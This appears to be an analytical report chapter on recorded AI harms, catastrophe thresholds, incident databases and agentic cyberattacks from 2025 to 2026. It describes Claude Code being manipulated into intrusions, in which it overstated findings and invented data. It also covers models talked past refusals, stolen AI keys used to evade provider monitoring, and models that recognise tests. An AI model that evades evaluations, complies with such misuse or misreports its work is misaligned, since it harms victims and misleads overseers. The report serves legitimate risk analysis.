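# Recorded harm from general-purpose AI and modelled catastrophes in cyber, chemical and biological misuse

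## Realised harm, catastrophic scenarios and how each is measured

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task, unlike software that does one job, such as reading X-rays. It includes the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and tools that generate images, voices and video. Fraudsters have used these systems to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money, school students have used them to make pornographic images of classmates, and criminal groups have used them in cyberattacks. Developers and governments also plan for harms from these systems that have not yet happened, such as a cyberattack that does billions of dollars of damage, or a chemical or biological attack in which a language model helps someone kill large numbers of people.

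Recorded harm from general-purpose AI is hard to compare with catastrophic scenarios. The record is a list of cases, most of them small compared with the scenarios. A catastrophic scenario describes a path from misuse to mass casualties or enormous losses, sometimes with a probability attached. Any comparison depends on what counts as harm, how big a catastrophe has to be, and what each method of measurement can detect.

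### What has happened and what has not

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm that has already occurred from potential harm at the start of its chapter on risks. It says that general-purpose AI systems "are already causing real-world harm", then turns to further risks "that have not yet materialised". It adds that a risk's inclusion in the chapter does not mean it is likely or severe. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, provided guidance for the report.

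The risks of general-purpose AI can be sorted by mechanism into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, and each group includes both harms already seen and harms not yet seen. Within malicious use, scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent are well documented, but nobody has systematic figures on how common or serious they are. AI-driven manipulation occurs but is not yet widespread. Criminals and state-associated attackers use AI in cyber operations, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence concerns model capabilities rather than recorded harm. AI systems can supply relevant information, including expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

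Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Their own evidence stops before December 2025.

### Incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also runs a monitor of AI incidents, has a vocabulary for this divide. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an *AI incident* if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of these kinds:

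- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The definitions of hazard and incident list the same harms and differ only in the verb.

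Psychological harm counts as harm to health, financial loss counts as harm to property, and misuse counts as use, so a fraud with a cloned voice is an incident. A near miss is a hazard, so a planned attack that police stop before anyone is harmed would also be a hazard.

Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's design, training and operating context among hazards. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and treats dangerous capabilities themselves as the hazard, because the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapon. The broader usage is convenient here, so "hazard" means an event or capability that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. This includes the capabilities of a model that could help with a weapon but never has.

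The OECD scheme also ranks incidents by severity. A single death makes an incident *serious*. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Neither definition sets a dollar threshold, and Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious.

### How large a catastrophe is

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's archived text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

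New York's bill for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm" and, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, which Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe as the law's final version. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and adopts California's threshold and almost all of its wording. Comparisons from before the amendment, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), still list the thresholds as 100 people in New York and 50 in California.

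| Definition | People | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI disaster" | No figure; a community may be unable to cope | No figure | Perset and Aranda |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE bill before the amendment | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | TechRepublic |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | New York State Senate |
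| Academic usage | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | No figure | Chin |

Nothing about the technology makes 50 people the natural threshold. California's bill once set it at 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The two states' laws differ from Chin's definition by a factor of tens of thousands, so two people who argue about "catastrophic AI risk" may have different events in mind.

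The legal definitions also require the harm to come from a single incident, so a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would not count, even though they total $2 billion. And the model must do one of a few listed things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight"; or evade the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, this covers the release of a chemical weapon with a model's expert help but not a $2 billion intrusion in which a person directs the model step by step.

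Deaths and financial losses are easy to count. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article on the definitions, notes that reputational and psychological harms are harder to quantify. Much of the abuse already recorded would score very low on the scale these laws use.

### Records, experiments and models

Incident databases, court files and company reports cover only past events that someone noticed and chose to report. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims of AI-enabled fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. These records also don't count the people who could have been harmed, so they can't show how common a harm is. Surveys of victims can help measure the rate of common harms, but not of attacks that have never taken place. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate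 images of them without consent.

Experiments test what people can do with AI under controlled conditions, whether or not anyone has tried it in practice. Researchers set participants a task, give only some of them an AI system, and compare the results. However, volunteers differ from attackers, and the tasks are safe substitutes for dangerous ones. According to the 2026 report, quoted in Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or who publish the results, also risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and governments often classify the relevant data.

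Risk models estimate what harm might follow. Chin's model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a simple chain of events in which an AI model has the capability, somebody releases an agent, and mass injury and death result. Chin observes that AI risk management puts less emphasis on numbers than finance, where a risk model is a mathematical object with probability distributions. Modellers who do quantify AI risk need to estimate the number of likely attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They draw these inputs from historical base rates (how often such events happened before AI), experiments and expert judgement, and the result is only as reliable as the weakest input.

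### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a task, or how much more often they succeed, with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. For success rates, it can be expressed as a ratio or a difference. If 2 in 100 people complete a task without AI and 6 in 100 complete it with AI, uplift is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 as a ratio, or 6% − 2% = 4 percentage points as a difference.

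A threefold increase in the success rate could be a rise from 2% to 6%, which is 4 percentage points, or from 30% to 90%, which is 60. The difference gives the number of extra successes directly, so 4 points means 40 more per 1,000 attempts. A modeller can use the ratio to scale up a historical base rate. But the ratio cannot be calculated if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero, and this can easily happen in a small trial of a hard task.

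Both versions contain the rate without AI. This is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the AI system, and choosing it badly can make the whole estimate wrong. The fair comparison is with the search engine, textbooks and other resources the person would have used, since almost everyone has some. Bengio and colleagues describe a persuasion experiment in which people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, and by 9 points after talking to another human. The AI's estimated effect is therefore 8 points if the comparison is a human persuader, but 17 if it is no conversation, assuming that people left alone do not change their minds.

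SB 53 contains a rough legal version of the same test. It excludes the risk from information a model provides if the public can already get that information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

Incident records rarely show what would have happened without AI. In the invented example above, a database would list all six successes per hundred as AI-assisted, although two would have occurred anyway, and the individual files would not show which two. A trial can supply the missing comparison because it has a group without AI. But because a trial recruits its participants, it cannot measure whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack.

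### Capability thresholds

Developers test models for dangerous abilities because they cannot wait for deaths to measure the danger. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protections. For example, if tests suggest that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards such as filters on the model's answers, or limits who may use it.

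Such thresholds began as voluntary policy. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for their most advanced models in 2025. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and what protections follow. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

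A developer that treats a threshold as reached is making a claim, often a cautious one, about what a model can do. Developers introduced the safeguards of 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, which is a weaker finding than proof that the models did. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability before release, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. The chapters on cyber and on biological and chemical scenarios cover which models have crossed which thresholds.

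### From attempts to expected deaths

Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. For deliberate attacks the simplest way to put this into numbers is:

*expected damage a year = attempts a year × chance of success × damage per success*

In an invented case, there are 10 attempts a year, each has a 1% chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 a year, although no actual year would have 100 deaths. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Roughly nine years in ten would therefore have no deaths, and nearly all the others would have 1,000. Tail risk is the part of the total that comes from rare and very large events like these.

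Now let AI raise the chance of success to 2%. Expected deaths double to 200 a year, yet 0.98 to the tenth power is still about 0.82, so 82% of years remain quiet. (What a run of quiet years can prove is a question for later.)

An attack usually takes several steps, and modellers often estimate the chance of success at each one separately. If an attack needs four steps and each has a 30% chance once the previous one has worked, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If AI raises the chance at one step to 60%, the overall chance doubles, and if it does so at two steps, the overall chance quadruples. If the attacker is bound to fail at one step with or without AI, the overall chance stays at zero however much AI helps with the other three.

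The same expected number of deaths can also come from very different events. A thousand attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success and one death per success, give 100 expected deaths, but those deaths would occur every year, and a reasonably good incident database would record many of them.

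## What AI incident databases record

Three public databases track harm from AI in every field: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They cover self-driving cars and facial recognition as well as chatbots and image generators, so general-purpose AI accounts for only part of each total. They also overlap, because MIT's tracker reclassifies the AI Incident Database's entries, and both that database and the OECD monitor draw heavily on press reports.

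### How an event becomes an entry

Members of the public and specialists send news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether they describe an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and harm or a near miss. Editors also apply a but-for test, using public documents to judge whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They record what those documents allege and do not rule on whether it is true.

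Each entry covers one event, however many articles describe it and however many people it hurts. If a victim sues a year later, editors add the lawsuit to the existing entry. A coordinated scam campaign can be a single entry, although editors may add another for an episode within it that researchers would want to find separately. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many people were harmed, and editors deliberately record a few harms twice.

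The database also counts near harms as incidents. If a caller with a cloned voice persuades someone to transfer money but a bank employee stops the transfer, Atherton and McGregor class this as a near harm, while under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard. Editors normally leave out errors that stay inside a test, as well as demonstrations of weaknesses that nobody has exploited.

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither from a short summary. The models then classify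 each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If the summary suggests an incident but two of three articles are classified as hazards, the event is labelled a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in the type of harm and its severity from three of the articles.

To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and uses o3-mini to check whether the new event belongs with any of them. The monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably appear as separate events. Coverage of a trial, for example, can create a second entry for a harm already listed. The process dates from November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling older entries to match, which makes long-run trends less certain.

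MIT's tracker uses a language-model pipeline built by Arcola AI to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity, and adds no events of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the total at 1,600 incidents and warns that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. On the tracker's timeline page, the Initiative claims that the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article on this.

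| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of events | Submitted documents | Automated news search | AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models | Language models, with human spot checks |
| One entry | One event, including near harms | One group of news reports on an incident or hazard | One AI Incident Database entry |
| Recent total | 362 incidents in 2025 | 435 incidents in January 2026 | 1,600 incidents, all years |

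### Totals by year

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), reported a 56.4% rise from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The annual total stayed below 100 until 2022.

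The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. It records more because its search is automated, covers many languages and needs no editor's time. Its output is uncertain, though, because the OECD's methodology page gives two different averages for incidents and hazards combined, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 300 and 900 a month.

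### Which harms dominate

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of the AI Incident Database's entries every year from 2021 to 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found. So did harms that somebody caused intentionally. Failures from a lack of capability or robustness fell as a share, although their number could still have grown, since the total did. Tools for making images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents. An older page of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds that most incidents from malicious actors in the previous three years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and apparently very few were cyberattacks. (The next chapter counts AI-assisted intrusions from better sources.)

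The tracker also scores severity from 1, "negligible", to 5, "catastrophic". According to the AI Incident Database, the developers added a separate scale for deaths, financial losses and damaged property because the tracker's risk categories did not cover them. Only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports. Toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer negligible scores each year. A language model assigns these scores from reports that vary in detail, so a vague report can produce a doubtful score.

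*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents in which generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video, was at fault. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database and a similar hand-edited collection, the AIAAIC repository. The paper excludes the OECD monitor because software compiles it and because its definition of an incident is broader.

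Two researchers coded each incident for the type of output, the group harmed, the harm and the failure that led to it. They trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They could assign each incident up to two harmed groups, up to two harms and any number of failures.

When a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred, the coders imagined the worst case and coded that. In one report, a chatbot convinced its user to have her dog put down. The coders assumed this was the wrong decision and that she suffered significant harm. Some of the harms in the study may therefore never have happened, and its figures are a better guide to the kinds of harm people report than to how many occurred.

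Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents, or about 40%. Problematic collection and use of data came next with 86, then undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI with 80, and hallucination, in which a system presents something false as fact, with 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of fake images.

Text systems accounted for 219 incidents. Image systems accounted for 93, video for 76 and audio for 49, which together is almost as many as text. The other 62 incidents involved more than one type of output. Hallucination was common among text systems, and typical cases involved invented citations in court filings. For every other type of output, malicious use was the most common failure. Most of the malicious incidents that involved impersonation, political deception, psychological harm or financial loss used deepfakes, which are fabricated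 recordings or images of real people.

Recorded malicious use comes largely from tools that imitate a face or a voice, which limits how far the record can be used to learn about the catastrophic scenarios. The cyber and biological scenarios depend on language models that give technical help or operate computers, and a rise in deepfake fraud is weak evidence about either ability.

Velázquez and colleagues earlier analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most harmed the system's user and were not malicious. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed other people, and that malicious use was the most common failure, though still a minority of incidents. They attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. The methods may also have contributed, because Velázquez's team used language models to classify the incidents, while Li's team classified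 them by hand.

### Fraud

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) provides the best measure of fraud with AI. It collects complaints from the public, and its report for 2025 was the first to separate those that refer to AI. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of more than $893 million. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those that referred to AI made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

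The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $21,000 in all complaints, but the mix of crimes differs between the two groups. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) confirms that investment fraud was the largest source of losses overall. Such fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, or 41% of all losses, according to an IC3 brochure, and for $632 million, or 71%, of losses in complaints that mentioned AI. Much of the higher average could therefore reflect the large sums that people lose in fake investments, so it does not show that AI makes a given fraud more profitable.

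In the brochure, losses in complaints that mentioned AI were slightly below those from romance and confidence fraud ($929 million) and above those from impersonation of government officials ($797.9 million). But AI is a tool, not a type of crime, so the same case can count as both romance fraud and AI fraud.

IC3's figure depends on what people write in their complaints. Victims who do not realise that a voice on the phone was synthetic will not mention AI, and others may blame AI for a scam that did not use it. The figure also does not measure uplift, because some of these victims would have lost the same money to a human impostor, and there is no way to tell from the complaints how many.

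### Sexual images and harm from chatbots

The databases contain many cases of sexual images made without consent, but they cannot show how common the abuse is. Li and colleagues found that psychological harm from malicious use came mostly from pornographic material made of people without their knowledge. Where they could identify the "nudification" tool, it ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. This abuse is hard for developers to police because people can run such models on their own computers, where the developer has no accounts to ban.

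The survey that Bengio and colleagues cite is a better guide to the size of the problem. In it, 2.2% of respondents, or roughly 350 people, reported such images of themselves. The AI Incident Database recorded about that many incidents of all kinds in 2025. Even the survey leaves out victims who never discovered the images.

Psychological harm from chatbots is hard to record as an event because it can build up over months of conversation without occurring at any one moment. Li and colleagues point out that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so gradual harms such as psychological dependence and isolation rarely appear in them. Some cases are still recorded, and Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in which chatbots contributed to delusions were among those increasing in the AI Incident Database.

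Conversation records give more detail. According to Stanford HAI, Zhang and colleagues studied more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. They identified six categories of harm, including self-inflicted harm, verbal abuse and privacy violations. The chatbot was sometimes abusive itself and sometimes encouraged or helped with a user's harmful behaviour. The researchers also found that users could go along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or rely on the chatbot.

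Excerpts from one online community cannot show what share of Replika's users came to harm. Even a complete count of users who express distress to a chatbot would not show whether they would have been distressed without it, because people also turn to chatbots when they are already distressed. Measuring harm would require comparing chatbot users with similar people who did not use one.

### A biological entry with no victims

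In April 2026 the OECD's monitor added an entry with the title *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*. The press coverage reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had given scientists detailed instructions, and that security experts whom AI companies had hired documented several such cases. It also mentioned a person whom police had arrested for planning an attack after consulting AI. (Arrests of this kind, including one over a ricin plot in Gujarat, have a chapter of their own.)

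Under the OECD's definitions, tests of what chatbots can do and an attack that police stop in time are both hazards. The entry describes no injuries or deaths, but the monitor labelled it an incident and listed death, injury and damage to the public interest as types of harm.

The monitor publishes a machine-written explanation for each label, and this one shows the mistake. It cites the experts' tests as confirmation that AI enabled harm. It says the arrest indicates "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm", although the attack never took place and so injured nobody. It ends by describing uses of AI that "have led or could lead to significant harm", which combines incidents, where AI has led to harm, with hazards, where it could.

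There is a case for the label, because the OECD's definition includes indirect harm and harm to communities, and news of a plot could frighten people. But this would justify at most the public-interest tag, not listing death.

A count of the monitor's biological misuse incidents, filtered for death, would include this one even though nobody in it died. The correct number may be zero, so a single wrong label can account for the whole count, whereas it would hardly matter in a total of several hundred frauds. A chart by year would show biological deaths from AI appearing for the first time in 2026. Follow-up articles published after the four-day limit could turn one false entry into several.

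The voting rule offers limited protection against this error. It would correct an odd reading of one article, but the same model reads all of them, and if it tends to misclassify dangerous capabilities as harm, it can do so each time. One entry is not enough to show how often this happens.

Another of the monitor's entries, *AI Chatbot Used to Plan and Execute Triple Murder in Bengaluru*, lists death as a type of harm. A couple is accused of murdering three family members after asking a chatbot for advice over six months, and police have requested the chatbot's logs. The label fits if the chatbot contributed to the killings, though the couple might have carried them out without it. A count of entries tagged with death would give this case, in which three people died, the same weight as the bioweapon article.

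Editors at the AI Incident Database would probably treat the two parts of the bioweapon article separately. They would class the experts' tests as an *issue*, the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur. They could record the arrest as a near harm if the reports showed that the plot could easily have succeeded and that AI played an important part in it. A researcher counting people harmed would still have to exclude that entry.

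### Why the counts are hard to interpret

News coverage determines much of what enters the databases. Atherton and McGregor expect the databases to contain too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language media, and too few from inside private organisations or among marginalised groups. Li and colleagues warn that sensational topics such as deepfake impersonation may get too much coverage, while problems that arise during a model's development stay hidden because companies have little reason to report them. Deepfakes may therefore dominate their own results partly because journalists like to write about them. The OECD's multilingual search reduces the language bias, but it still finds only what news outlets publish.

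*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on seven years of incident reporting, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Even when an entry is well documented, editors may not know the cause of the incident, the extent or severity of the harm, or which system was involved.

The databases also don't record how often people use AI or how many people it affects, so their counts can't be converted into rates. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% if AI use doubled over that period, but risen by about 24% if use grew by a quarter. The total would also rise if journalists paid more attention to incidents. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers against treating the counts as safety rates.

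Surveys can measure how common incidents are because they also reach people who have had none. Stanford HAI reports a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and McKinsey in which 8% of organisations said they had experienced AI incidents in 2024, and the same share said so in 2025. Among these organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents seem to have become more frequent in affected organisations without affecting a larger share of organisations. The survey had no respondents from China and could include only incidents that business leaders knew about and were willing to admit.

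The FBI's IC3 received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, about 62 times the number of incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the databases leave out, because complaints to IC3 cover only part of all fraud and one incident can have many victims. Stanford HAI describes a wave of scams in which fraudsters used deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him. Database editors could record the whole campaign as one incident, while the police would count each victim's complaint separately.

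## Cyberattacks carried out with language models, November 2025 to November 2026

In 2023 and 2024, attackers used language models mostly for help with single tasks, such as writing a phishing email or a piece of malware. From November 2025, AI companies and security firms began to describe attacks in which the model carried out much of the attack itself. In these attacks the model runs as an *agent*, meaning it uses software tools to take many actions in a row with little human direction.

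Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their models. These records, called provider telemetry, can show how an attacker used a model, but not always what the attacker later did with the stolen data. Security firms examine traces left in a victim's network or on servers that attackers left open.

### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had noticed in mid-September. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. As many as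 four of the attempts succeeded.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each attack. The model found weaknesses, exploited them and kept working inside the networks it had entered. Another report in the AI Incident Database quotes Anthropic's claim that this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The OECD's monitor labels the campaign an incident, citing the successful breaches (OECD, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, 2025). The label fits the definition, since the harm had already happened.

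Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much of the difficulty it handled. Four to six decisions may take a person minutes and still determine whether the attack succeeds. People also had to build the framework that directed Claude before any attack could start. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system in an interview quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and security. He thought that once the framework existed, one person could do what would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

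Lawfare reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. An attacker who has to check every such claim saves less labour by using the model.

All these figures come from Anthropic. Outsiders would need the conversation records to check the 80–90% estimate, which also depends on how one divides an intrusion into tasks and whether one weights them. The number of successful break-ins is small and easier to interpret. Klein's estimate that one person can replace ten is a judgement, because nobody ran the same campaign without Claude.

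### GTG-20006 and the theft of government and drone data

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical of misuse. The attackers in the cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. (The biological cases in the same publication belong to a later chapter.)

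Anthropic considers the targets and methods of a group it calls GTG-20006 consistent with Russian state espionage. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation. The group's targets were mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and included ministries, military and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, but this figure covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live operations, so it isn't a count of victims.

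The group did take a great deal from some of them:

- more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa;
- email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute;
- the contents of mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components, and a complete software kit for a drone's vision system.

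It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel WiFi, which let it target guests connected with Ukraine. In all, it used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

The change Anthropic stresses most is how quickly the group could replace its tools. Once security products can detect a piece of malware, its developers have to rewrite it, which slows them down. GTG-20006 had agents watch for these detections and rebuild the malware until the products missed it again. The human operators mainly refined the automated workflows when needed. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers could now evade new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

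Anthropic doesn't say how long a rebuild takes with or without AI, so the size of the speed-up is unknown. A state espionage service would probably have targeted many of the same ministries and drone makers anyway. The uplift in this case is therefore the data the group couldn't have stolen with its own programmers, and the list of stolen data doesn't show which data that is.

### GTG-50014 and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

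ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and then demands money to keep it private. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. The clusters used different tools but followed much the same plan, from harvesting passwords and access keys to extortion.

The attackers stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers. They put the data on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, although Anthropic doesn't say that they copied them all. They also claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but they had a reason to exaggerate.

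Attacks on companies that run software for other businesses affected the most victims. One affiliate broke into such a provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In an attack on another provider, the intruder took data from thousands of customer organisations and used Claude to understand the provider's systems and build tools for bulk export.

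Anthropic also reports that one attack went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and that in another the attackers began taking data in bulk within hours of first access. Operators often told the AI what they wanted and left it to work out an unfamiliar network, which they may not have understood themselves.

Some of the scale came from ordinary automation. A French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a conventional scanning program to search them for access keys that developers had left inside. Claude matters more at the next stage, when the attacker has a working key to an unfamiliar system.

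### Attacks that run on stolen AI accounts

ShinyHunters affiliates stole access keys for AI services during their break-ins and switched to using those keys for their own work. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. He took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform.

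GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days to try to use a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but every attempt to reach one failed.

Underground shops resell stolen access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several cases in 2026 in which intruders used up victims' paid AI and computing allowances. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst case reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

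This trade weakens both safeguards and AI companies' monitoring. An attacker using a stolen key looks like the paying customer, so the company may not notice the attacker, and a ban also cuts off the customer. AI companies cannot see how attackers use models that run on the attackers' own machines. Refusals seem to give uneven protection. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that most attackers whose traces it examined could persuade models to comply without sophisticated tricks.

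### How Google's finding changed between September and November

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports regularly on how attackers use AI. Its February 2026 report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary, most of the uses the group had seen helped human operators rather than replacing them, and there was no evidence that attackers had widely deployed agents. By May, the group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use.

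Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 8 edition included a theft of login details that took less than six hours from planning to execution. A suspected criminal had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several AI agents there. The agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and changed internet addresses to keep going. The campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. Even so, Google had "not yet observed" attackers deploying "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*.

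On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had found an unprotected server with a framework called exploit_agent, which connects several language models. The framework analyzes updates to popular web applications, identifies the flaw the developer has fixed, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation with no human involved.

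Those two stages are only part of an intrusion. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out several gaps in what Google disclosed, and the evidence differs by stage:

| Stage of the attack | What Google reported |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw from a software update | Automated |
| Writing the attack | Automated |
| Launching it | Automated |
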